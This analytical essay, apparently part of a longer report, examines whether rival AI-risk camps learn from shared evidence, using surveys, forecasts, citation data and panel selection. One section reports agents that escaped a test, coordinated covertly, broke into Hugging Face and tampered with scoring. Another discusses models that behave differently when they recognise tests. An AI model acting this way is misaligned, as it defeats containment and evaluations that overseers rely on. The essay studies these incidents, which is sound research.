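The numbers depend on how organisers ask for them. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. An employee thought the effect would be smaller for the tournament's participants, but nobody had tested this. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) criticises the institute for reporting that experts gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, when it had asked them what share of the panel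 would later say that this had happened. The institute corrected the wording, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

Even an accurate probability is a poor guide to policy beliefs. Hadshar reports that the tournament's participants also divided imaginary resources among risks. Both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers, although the experts' estimate of the probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The groups differed only when they divided $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything on catastrophic risks. In that case, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first after the tournament. An organiser could therefore have reported agreement or deadlock, depending on whether they had asked only where the next dollar should go or only for probabilities.

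Neither kind of question would reveal much about the AI ethics camp, which had no group of its own in any of these exchanges.

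## Which questions about AI risk can be settled with shared evidence

In the forecasting exchanges, worried and sceptical participants disagreed most about a future nobody can yet observe. According to the data hypothesis, rivals learn more from each other on questions where both sides accept the data and theory. In AI, such questions are mostly about what a system can do today. The camps share much less evidence about how AI affects society, and almost none about whether people will keep control of it in the long run.

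### Five questions, ranked

| Rank | Question | Evidence both sides can accept | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How well does AI perform cyber tasks? | Whether a system solved a puzzle or broke in | Whether success shows strong AI or weak defences |
| 2 | How well does AI do defined software work? | Whether the finished program passes its tests | Whether the skill carries over to open-ended work |
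| 3 | How does AI affect jobs? | Employment figures | How much of a change AI caused, and what will follow |
| 4 | How much does AI help novices in biology? | Comparisons of people with and without a model on harmless tasks | Whether such tasks resemble building a weapon |
| 5 | Will people keep control of AI in the long run? | Some behaviour of current systems | Which theory applies, and whether estimates mean anything |

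Cyber tasks are a good first example because success is easy to check. OpenAI tests its models on ExploitGym, which Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* describes as 898 capture-the-flag puzzles. In each, a system has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, so rivals can hardly disagree about whether it succeeded.

In the most discussed cyber result of 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test and broke into Hugging Face. Several sceptics accepted what this implied about the models' abilities. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called OpenAI's account mainly public relations, but said that language models were getting quite good at finding security flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve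 in cybersecurity.

People agree less about how impressive the break-in was. Kapoor and Narayanan report that cybersecurity practitioners mostly didn't consider it a new milestone. In *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) quotes an investor who stressed that the agents had found 14 working access keys in public code. A break-in's success depends on the victim's defences as well as the attacker's skill, so a fixed set of puzzles is a better measure of skill.

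Sceptics help to produce the evidence on how well AI does defined software work. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a project from April 2026 that evaluates AI on long, messy tasks, and an essay from May that asks whether Google's agents really built an operating system for $916. In August they concluded from two case studies that agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research. Someone who helps to design a test has less excuse to dismiss its results. But Narayanan also argues, in his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, that evaluating a model does not show whether products built on it are useful. So he could accept a high score and still expect AI to change the economy slowly.

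Data on jobs are plentiful, but people can accept the same data and still disagree about AI's effect on employment. In 2026 the UN panel, whose members had very different concerns, accepted both the American evidence that young people's employment had fallen and the Danish evidence of almost no effect. A worried reader can treat the American data as an early sign, while a sceptic can point to Denmark or ask whether something other than AI explains the American fall.

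How much AI helps novices make biological weapons is harder to settle because nobody can run the decisive experiment. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use harmless tasks, and a sceptic can always object that the dangerous steps are harder. The camps have come closer on precautions than on the size of the effect. Bengio's 2026 safety report describes companies' new safeguards, and Kapoor and Narayanan list biological risk among the specific dangers that deserve investment in defences.

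Long-run loss of control comes last because the camps do not agree on what would count as a measurement. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called probabilities of existential risk too unreliable to inform policy and described them as speculation dressed up in numbers. Worried experts often rely on theory instead, especially "instrumental convergence", the argument that almost any goal gives a system reason to preserve itself, which Russell illustrates with a coffee-fetching robot. Many AI experts have never studied that theory.

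### What the experts disagree about

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that supported the study. The respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

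People in the survey's "controllable tool" cluster tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated, that future systems would have no goals of their own, and that people could switch them off. Those in the "uncontrollable agent" cluster expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Because the two groups have different ideas of what AI is, they may interpret the same test result differently.

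Field also found that respondents who knew less about safety research worried less. In the survey, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. Among those who knew "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than people), 15% thought we could always switch AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

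The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. Field calls the link strong, but he reports a correlation of only −0.23 between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in people's answers. Part of that correlation probably comes from safety researchers, who know these terms from their work. Their average agreement that we can always switch AI off was 1.29 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.93 for academics. Skepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find the whole idea implausible have little reason to read about it.

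Part of the survey tested whether information changes minds. Field randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts, including a warning by Russell and a news article that did not mention existential risk. Respondents' views shifted slightly at most, and he found no statistically significant difference between the texts. The reading took under five minutes, so this result hardly refutes his explanation, but it gives a forum's organisers little reason to expect a briefing paper to change views much.

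The gaps in knowledge also went both ways, since the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning methods. On a panel, an engineer might therefore need someone to explain instrumental convergence, while a safety theorist might need to hear how engineers train and test current models.

*Why They Disagree*, by Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong (first released in December 2025, revised in September 2026), examines what guests said about AI on 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Koçak and her co-authors used language models to break each guest's argument into claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for "root" disagreements, which would remain even if the pair settled every other one.

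The table compares how often each kind of claim appeared in the arguments with how often it was the underlying cause of a disagreement. The small remainder was about definitions.

| Kind of claim | Existential risk: share of claims | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of claims | Jobs: share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% | 29% | 38% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% | 19% | 48% |
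| Current facts | 39% | 19% | 34% | 8% |
| Values | 17% | 11% | 16% | 7% |

Guests talked a lot about current facts but seldom disagreed about them. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure. On jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts, so better figures on last year's hiring would leave much of that dispute unresolved.

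About a third of the disagreements about AI companions were over values, because guests argued over whether a relationship with a machine can count as real human connection. However, there were few arguments, and this share was not significantly higher than the researchers would have expected from how often guests mentioned values.

Both studies suggest that worried and sceptical experts disagree mainly about how AI works and what it will do, so their dispute is partly conceptual and partly factual. Researchers can test a causal claim about how training produces deception. But many of the disputed facts are about the future, and researchers can do little to check a forecast for 2100 before then.

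Neither study gives good reason to think the dispute over AI risk is entirely non-moral. *Why They Disagree* compares people who discussed the same topic, so it can't detect disagreement about which topic deserves priority, which is the AI ethics camp's main complaint. It also warns that people's stated reasons may differ from their private ones. Field asked only one clearly moral question, whether some AI systems may deserve moral concern. Of his respondents, 57% agreed, and respondents' answers had little to do with their other beliefs. One respondent wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a concern that measuring a model's abilities would not resolve.

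### Models that respond to being tested

The natural-systems hypothesis holds that rival coalitions learn from each other more easily when the system they study contains no strategists. Until recently, AI models seemed to share much of this advantage. They lose part of it when they can recognise a test, and Bengio's 2026 safety report found that models increasingly do recognise tests.

A simple equation shows how this spoils the evidence:

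R = dt + (1 − d)m

The rate of bad behaviour that researchers observe in tests can depend on how often the model recognises that it is being tested. For example, a model might never misbehave in tests it recognises but misbehave in 10% of the others. If it recognises half of the tests, researchers see a rate of 5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them and is otherwise unchanged, they see 1%. A sceptic could take the fall as proof of better training, while a worried expert could take it as proof that the model has become better at recognising tests. To decide between them, researchers would need to know what share of the tests each version recognises, which is hard to measure.

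A test can also exaggerate the danger. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, pointed out that OpenAI had disabled guardrails that its public products would have had, and he regarded the incident as an upper bound on how bad things could be. The agents were also trying to get a good score, which gave them a reason to cheat that they might not have had in ordinary use. In the equation, t may then be higher than m.

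People can accept that it is a problem if AI models behave differently during tests without believing that models have motives. Software in some Volkswagen diesel cars recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for AI would be monitoring models in ordinary use, but AI companies hold the records of that use and may have their own reasons to withhold them.

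Even a careful count of incidents can include one side's assumptions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR scores overreach by how far an agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Marcus quotes at length, denies that agents think or want anything, so he could accept the list but could hardly accept a scale that assumes agents know what they are doing. A more neutral version might record only what agents did, such as which systems they entered and which logs they changed. Even then, the total might rise partly because people searched more thoroughly for incidents.

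### Different readings of the Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face is a useful test of what shared evidence can settle, because experts from every camp could read much the same record. PBS's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* reports similar events at Anthropic and Meta, but outside investigators examined this case, which involved OpenAI, in the most detail.

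Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how agents coordinated a multi-day attack through an unapproved message board. According to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, OpenAI had expected the agents to work separately. Instead, they divided the work, and some tried to interfere with the scoring.

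Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the omissions they note. A reader who commented on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still objected to the terms OpenAI had set for the investigation, and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the American transport safety board gets after a crash. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes what METR says a fuller inquiry would cover. Investigators would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and ask whether the planned remedies would address its cause, which could take months.

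Sceptics nevertheless used the findings. The Cybernetic Forests essay draws on the METR report and OpenAI's own report to argue that models do not "go rogue". It repeats their finding that about 95% of the agents involved came from an unreleased internal model. The two sides therefore largely agreed on what the agents had done and mainly disputed why they had done it.

Many worried experts saw the break-in as a failure of alignment. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these experts expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, which would make such incidents more common and more damaging. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the break-in as documented evidence that warning patterns for loss of control are occurring in practice.

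Critics concerned with corporate power saw the incident as negligence. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, says in the institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that basic engineering practices would have prevented it. She thinks talk of autonomy lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its models look powerful. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, make a similar argument about the official inquiries, which include those of a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. They warn that investigators who concentrate on the model's behaviour may end up making the company's defence for it.

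Alignment and negligence are compatible explanations, since a company can both train a model badly and contain it badly. Kapoor and Narayanan accept parts of both accounts. They agree with security practitioners that OpenAI took inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented this incident, but they don't think those methods will be enough for more capable agents without further research. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they had argued that keeping AI under control required no technical breakthroughs. The two positions are consistent if ordinary research is enough, although Kapoor and Narayanan now emphasize unsolved problems more.

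Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, before a company releases a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. These are public changes in secondary beliefs by two of the best-known sceptics, so they are some of the clearest evidence of learning in the AI debate. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute the changes to new evidence. They credit the safety community with keeping up pressure on companies, but they do not say that its arguments changed their minds.

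They kept their broader view that AI's dangers would appear gradually. They think the incident supports it, because the agents attracted wide attention while they were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. A worried expert can accept all of this and draw the opposite lesson, since the next agents may hide better. The camps therefore agree about what investigators found in July's agents but disagree about what to expect from future ones.

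Marcus's example shows that the detail added by the investigation need not change an interpretation much. In July he wrote that the system had not developed a motive of its own and was "just trying to cheat on a test". At the end of August, after the reports were published, he endorsed Seth's complaint that describing the agents in humanlike terms drew attention away from poor containment. Yet in July he had also called for AI companies to slow down or pause, a policy usually associated with the worried camp.

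Rivals were closer on policy than on causes. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but still finds reason for concern. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and Marcus thinks only clear liability would make the industry slow down. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* argues that the policy response should be much the same whether the danger lies in the technology or in reckless teams. That seems right for containment rules but less convincing for liability, because a court may treat a company more leniently if it believes nobody could have foreseen what the agents did.

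Writers worried about AI risk also disagreed about what to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* favours a coordinated slowdown but doubts that one company should stop alone, estimating that doing so would slow progress by less than 10%.

Some people also change their minds on evidence that others cannot examine. Talking Points Memo discusses David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation. He joined in 2023, sceptical of both utopian and catastrophic predictions, and left about three years later unable to rule out the catastrophic ones. He may have learned from what he saw inside the company, or absorbed his colleagues' assumptions, as Talking Points Memo suggests. A sceptic outside OpenAI cannot tell which.

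The incident did raise the question of whether control methods can keep pace with more capable agents, which both sides could investigate together. Kapoor and Narayanan are cautiously optimistic that they can, given enough investment. The camps could agree in advance on a set of safeguards, let an independent team apply them to each new generation of agents, and record every escape. Repeated escapes from properly applied safeguards would count against Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism. A long run without escapes would be weaker evidence against the worried view, because an agent that recognised the test might not try to escape until the test was over.

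## How intense the conflict between the AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps is

Sceptics and worried experts could test safeguards for AI agents together because they disagree mainly about what those agents will do. The AI ethics and catastrophic-risk camps disagree mainly about which dangers deserve attention, and some of their best-known members have argued much more harshly. According to the conflict hypothesis, rivals learn little from each other if they are bitter enemies or indifferent. These two camps look like enemies in their public statements from 2023, but they mostly ignore each other in their research papers.

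### From a proposed truce to the letters of 2023

Stix and Maas worried about a public quarrel two years before it broke out. In *Bridging the Gap* they borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, meaning that people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. They thought this suitable where a problem is urgent and nobody can expect to settle the underlying dispute soon. For example, two researchers may both want more cautious norms for publishing AI research, one because criminals could use a new model against vulnerable people and the other because openly developing far more advanced systems could be dangerous.

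Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would treat divided researchers as competing interest groups. They drew this warning from nanotechnology, where a 2003 public debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced the field to a caricature. They contrasted this with the scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. Those scientists kept to concrete shared goals and helped prepare the 1972 arms control treaty.

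They also admitted that such an agreement has drawbacks. It may break down when AI changes, because nobody has worked out how far it extends, and careless wording may reduce it to vague principles. Two camps may also agree on policy X too soon and miss the chance to learn of an argument that would have led both to prefer policy Y.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, and the paper's authors objected. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter set priorities that benefited the institute's supporters, and that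 ignoring present harms was a privilege some people did not have.

The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) published a joint reply by Mitchell, Bender, Timnit Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. They accused the letter's backers of fearmongering and called longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future, a "dangerous ideology". They wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already occurring, such as the exploitation of workers. But they agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarks to identify synthetic media, a measure they had proposed in 2021.

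On 30 May, more than 350 people signed the one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Goudarzi, 2023), which gave critics another reason for suspicion. *AI and the falling sky* points to the conflicts of interest that arise when technology leaders lead public debates on ethics. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors of *Nature*, who in June urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

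### What could measure the conflict

A few angry statements do not show how intense the conflict was across two fields. Researchers could count attacks as a share of all statements in which one camp mentions the other. They would need to separate attacks on motives from criticism of arguments, both of which appear in the reply from DAIR, because an expert can criticise an argument severely and still be willing to learn from its author.

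Refusals to share a platform would also be informative, but only if organisers recorded whom they asked, since someone missing from a panel may never have been invited. To show competition for funding, researchers would need evidence that money for one camp came at the other's expense. Co-authorship and citations are much easier to count, but they measure contact, and two groups can have little contact without being in conflict, as chemists and historians do.

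### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on AI safety and ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classified the papers by keyword and analysed collaboration among the 4,564 authors who had written at least two. Their main result is that 83.1% of collaborations took place within one field.

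That figure apparently leaves out about half the authors. Roytburg and Miller classified 51% of them as mixed, because their papers matched keywords from both fields. The published percentages fit a formula that counts only the specialists:

H = (S + E) / (S + E + X)

Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5% of co-author pairs that include a safety researcher are within safety, and 68.2% of those that include an ethics researcher are within ethics. There are therefore about 2.77 safety pairs and 2.14 ethics pairs for every cross-field pair, so 83.1% of all pairs are within one field. If these specialists had chosen co-authors regardless of field, that share would have been about 51%. Cross-field pairs are thus about a third as common as chance would produce. The separation is real, but these figures leave out the many people who work on both subjects.

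The distance between the fields is also modest. Roytburg and Miller calculated how many pairs of authors are linked by a chain of five or fewer co-authorships. They found that 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics specialist are linked this closely, compared with the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random. Only 15.0% of pairs of ethics specialists are, so by this measure ethics researchers are, on average, slightly better connected to safety researchers than to each other.

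Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few brokers. The best-connected 1% of authors account for 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. But the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, so most of this concentration is unrelated to the divide.

### How researchers write about the other field

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines what researchers write about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, all available by July 2025. A language model scored each paper on how seriously it discusses the other field's positions and how far it combines the two fields' concerns. They used the scores to sort the papers into four groups.

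| Treatment of the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: little discussion and little combination | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence: combines concerns without discussing the other field's positions much | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging: discusses the other field seriously and combines concerns | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation: discusses the other field seriously but keeps its concerns apart or rejects them | 1.5% | 0.3% |

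Only 32 papers count as radical confrontation. Far more papers, 75% of those in ethics and 60% of those in safety, never refer to the other field.

The proportions are very different among papers that discuss the other field seriously. Of these, 26 of 47 ethics papers (55%) are confrontational, compared with 6 of 44 safety papers (14%). An ethics researcher who writes about AI safety is therefore about as likely to attack it as to look for common ground. Safety researchers rarely attack ethics, perhaps because they are less likely to feel that the other side has taken attention from them.

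"Radical confrontation" is too strong a description of some of these papers. One argument among them is that people who fear loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, a claim that a safety researcher could check and learn from.

The classification is also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately. Agreement was 0.48 for discussion and 0.38 for combination, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the later figures are not an independent check.

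Formal papers probably understate hostility, because reviewers and editors discourage insults. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their data may miss what happens on social media, where Gebru and Bender also criticised the pause letter. Not all safety researchers belong to the catastrophic-risk camp. Someone who makes image classifiers more reliable may have no opinion about extinction and no quarrel with either camp.

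### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

The ethics camp's main complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. If it doesn't, the camps have less reason to treat each other as rivals. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether it does in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about existential risk, immediate harms or AI's benefits, while a control group read none.

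The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, where the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

In the second study, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third study found a rise of 0.11 points, indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that there is no consistent evidence that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms.

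A person answering a survey can rate every danger as serious, but a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention. For example, when Bengio's team narrowed the 2026 safety report to emerging risks, it stopped covering bias and privacy, a decision that an experiment with newspaper headlines cannot detect.

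The distraction argument is also incomplete. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of it into two steps. It requires that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, and that this increase distracts people from present harms. The first step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear.

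### The case that conflict is too intense

The conflict hypothesis predicts that two camps will learn little from each other when their core beliefs conflict, and how a camp ranks AI's dangers is one of its policy core beliefs. The camps also differ over what developers can do. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) observes that ethics researchers believe developers can do something about social problems, while alignment researchers doubt that developers can solve even the technical ones. That difference can lead directly to a dispute over whether to blame a company or fear its product.

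Each side also distrusts the people behind the other's arguments. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that scholars have criticised AI safety's ties to effective altruism and longtermism for producing uniform views and excluding outsiders. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention people who dismiss ethics researchers for denying what AI can do. Roytburg and Miller describe a milder complaint, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for engineers to implement.

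Such distrust is a devil shift only if it exaggerates the opponents' power or malice. Some of the suspicion about money had a factual basis. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation gave the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. An ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, summarised in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), describes the safety community as small, close-knit and unusually influential in policy. But a large donation does not show that the institute's staff were insincere, and the headline experiments suggest that critics overestimated how much the institute's message influenced the public.

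A direct test would be to ask each camp what share of its opponents hold the view it finds most objectionable. Ethics researchers could guess what share of safety researchers are committed longtermists, for example, and safety researchers could guess what share of ethics researchers think AI's abilities are mostly hype. Anonymous surveys would then show how far off each guess was.

The best reply to this case is that the camps' factual claims are mostly compatible. Someone can believe both that hiring software discriminates and that people may lose control of advanced AI. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagree more directly. In *Why They Disagree*, 82% of the paired optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other, compared with 37% of those about jobs. The ethics and catastrophic-risk camps also agreed on some secondary matters despite their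 bitter conflict over the policy core. Even in March 2023, Mitchell and her co-authors endorsed some of the letter's proposals while condemning its priorities.

### The case that it is moderate

Both camps have reasons to support audits, transparency and liability. DAIR wanted companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. An essay in TIME notes that audits have already revealed bias in facial recognition and argues that they could also catch systems that subvert human control. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which rejects the emphasis on extinction, likewise argues that work on present concerns can help counter longer-term risks.

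Members of the two camps have also worked together since 2023. Nelson and Marda advised on the same safety reports as Russell, and Ressa and Bengio led the UN panel's work in 2026. There is now an International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name covers both fields. People who saw each other as enemies would probably not have joined these efforts.

However, this sort of cooperation doesn't require learning, because many of these experts worked alongside each other on separate subjects. Roytburg and Miller note that even the new association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in different tracks.

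The agreement has also proved as fragile as Stix and Maas warned. After the break-in at Hugging Face, both sides wanted accountability, but they had never settled whether an investigation should start with the system or with the people who built it.

### The case that there has been too little

The published papers most strongly support a third possibility, that the camps have learned little because they have ignored each other. Even an open-minded safety researcher cannot revise her beliefs about discrimination if she never reads about it.

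Indifference can also make a later quarrel worse. *Views on AI aren't binary* notes that the two communities have often not interacted in depth, and that this makes them more likely to talk past each other and become hostile. In March 2023, many researchers may have encountered the other camp mainly through an open letter or an angry reply to it.

Most of this silence may be ordinary specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal, but their scores measure only how much a paper contains about the other field. They do not compare safety and ethics with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and robotics, whose researchers may ignore each other just as much. People who join expert panels have often spoken publicly about the whole range of AI's risks, so they may be much more hostile, or much better informed, than the average author.

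A single level of conflict for both fields would hide these differences. In the earlier example of the inverted U, learning peaks at 1 when conflict is 0.5, the middle of its scale. Suppose half the researchers are almost indifferent, at 0.05, and half are bitter, at 0.95. Their average is also 0.5, but learning in both groups would be only 0.19. An organiser who measured only the average would wrongly expect learning to be at its peak.

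Present evidence suggests that conflict has been too low for learning among most researchers and too intense for it among some of the best-known people on each side. The first claim rests on thousands of papers, though they show more clearly that most researchers say little about the other camp than why. The second rests on a small number of statements, mostly from 2023, and nobody has shown that the people who made them speak for the ethics camp as a whole. Conflict may well be moderate among the experts who have since worked together on panels, but nobody measured it before they met.

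If indifference is the more common problem, organisers have less reason to avoid disagreement and more reason to choose questions that require the camps to answer each other. One good question is what a safety test can prove. Few papers in either field engage with the other field or combine its concerns with their own, but about three quarters of those that do, in each field, discuss the evidence for safety claims. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks do not define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a method meant to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true may only detect the word "not".

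## Who is invited, who accepts and what that does to consensus

A question that forces rival camps to answer each other is of little use if the people who disagree most do not take part. Organisers can, on purpose or by accident, assemble a panel whose members already nearly agree, and its report will then look much as if they had reached agreement by learning from each other.

### Five stages of selection

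The first stage is nomination. According to Bengio and colleagues, 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the UN each nominated one member of the advisory panel for the 2026 safety report. Governments often nominate people they already rely on. For example, Bengio lists the chief science advisers of Canada and the United Kingdom as members of the panel for the interim report.

The UN chose its scientific panel from an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications, about 65 for each place, from over 140 countries. The UN's *FAQ* lists the criteria as expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and of men and women, with some weight for governments' nominations. It does not mention a balance of views on AI's dangers, whereas the IPCC's officers are supposed to seek a range of scientific views when they choose authors.

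An invited expert who thinks talk of extinction distracts from real harms has a reason to decline a session on doomsday scenarios, because her presence would lend it credibility. The forums' published lists name only people who took part, so outsiders cannot tell who declined.

Some people who accept an invitation leave before the end. Two senior advisers to the interim safety report, Paul Christiano and Pascale Fung, left for jobs at the US AI Safety Institute and Meta. Neither left in protest, but departures for any reason can also change the balance of a group. In the persuasion tournament, experts dropped out far more often than superforecasters.

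The last stage of selection is signing. A scientist who attended one of the International Dialogues but refused to sign its statement would not be listed as a signatory. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI weakens this filter by not expecting members to endorse every point, so a member who disagrees with some points can stay on the list.

Small biases at each stage compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate has a 90% chance of passing each stage and someone with extreme views has a 70% chance. After five stages, 59% of the moderates remain (0.9⁵) but only 17% of the others (0.7⁵). If the two groups began equal in size, moderates would outnumber the others by about 3.5 to 1, although no single stage looked very unfair.

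### A smaller gap without learning

Two camps can appear closer to agreement when their most extreme members don't attend a forum, as another example with invented numbers shows. Five sceptics put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0, 1, 2, 10 and 12%, and five worried experts put it at 20, 25, 30, 60 and 65%. The averages are 5% and 40%, a gap of 35 points. Only the sceptics at 10 and 12% and the worried experts at 20, 25 and 30% attend the forum. Their averages are 11% and 25%, so the gap is 14 points before any discussion.

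The selection would not show in the overall average, which is 22.5% for all ten experts and 19.4% for the five who attend. An organiser could fairly say that the forum's average view is close to the field's, even though the forum has lost the disagreement at both ends of the range.

Now suppose that the forum works, and each person who attends moves two points towards the other side.

| | All ten, before | Five attending, before | Five attending, after | All ten, after |
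|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics' average | 5% | 11% | 13% | 5.8% |
| Worried experts' average | 40% | 25% | 23% | 38.8% |
| Gap in points | 35 | 14 | 10 | 33 |

A journalist who compared the forum's final gap with the well-known gap between the camps would report a fall of 25 points, of which 21 come from selection and four from learning. Across the camps as a whole, the gap has fallen by only two points, because half the experts did not attend. Researchers can avoid counting selection as learning by comparing the same people before and after the forum. The effect of news would remain, but a comparison group can reveal it.

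### Who sat on the four forums

Nobody has published private estimates for the members of the AI forums, so the next table sorts members by their public statements, the closest substitute. A person belongs to the catastrophic-risk or AI ethics camp if a public statement or official biography puts that camp's main concern first. Sceptics are people who have called AI catastrophe unlikely or too speculative to guide policy. An employer, a job title or a general specialism such as "responsible AI" is not enough to classify someone, and a forum's joint text does not count as evidence about its members.

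| Forum | People counted | Catastrophic-risk camp | AI ethics camp | Sceptics | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Chair and 24 senior advisers | 5 (20%) | 2 (8%) | 1 (4%) | 17 (68%) |
| UN scientific panel | 40 members | 1 (2.5%) | 3 (7.5%) | 0 | 36 (90%) |
| International Dialogues, first meeting | 19 signatories | At least 3 (16%) | None known | None known | Up to 16 (84%) |
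| Senate doomsday session | 17 participants | 3 (18%) | 2 (12%) | 2 (12%) | 10 (59%) |

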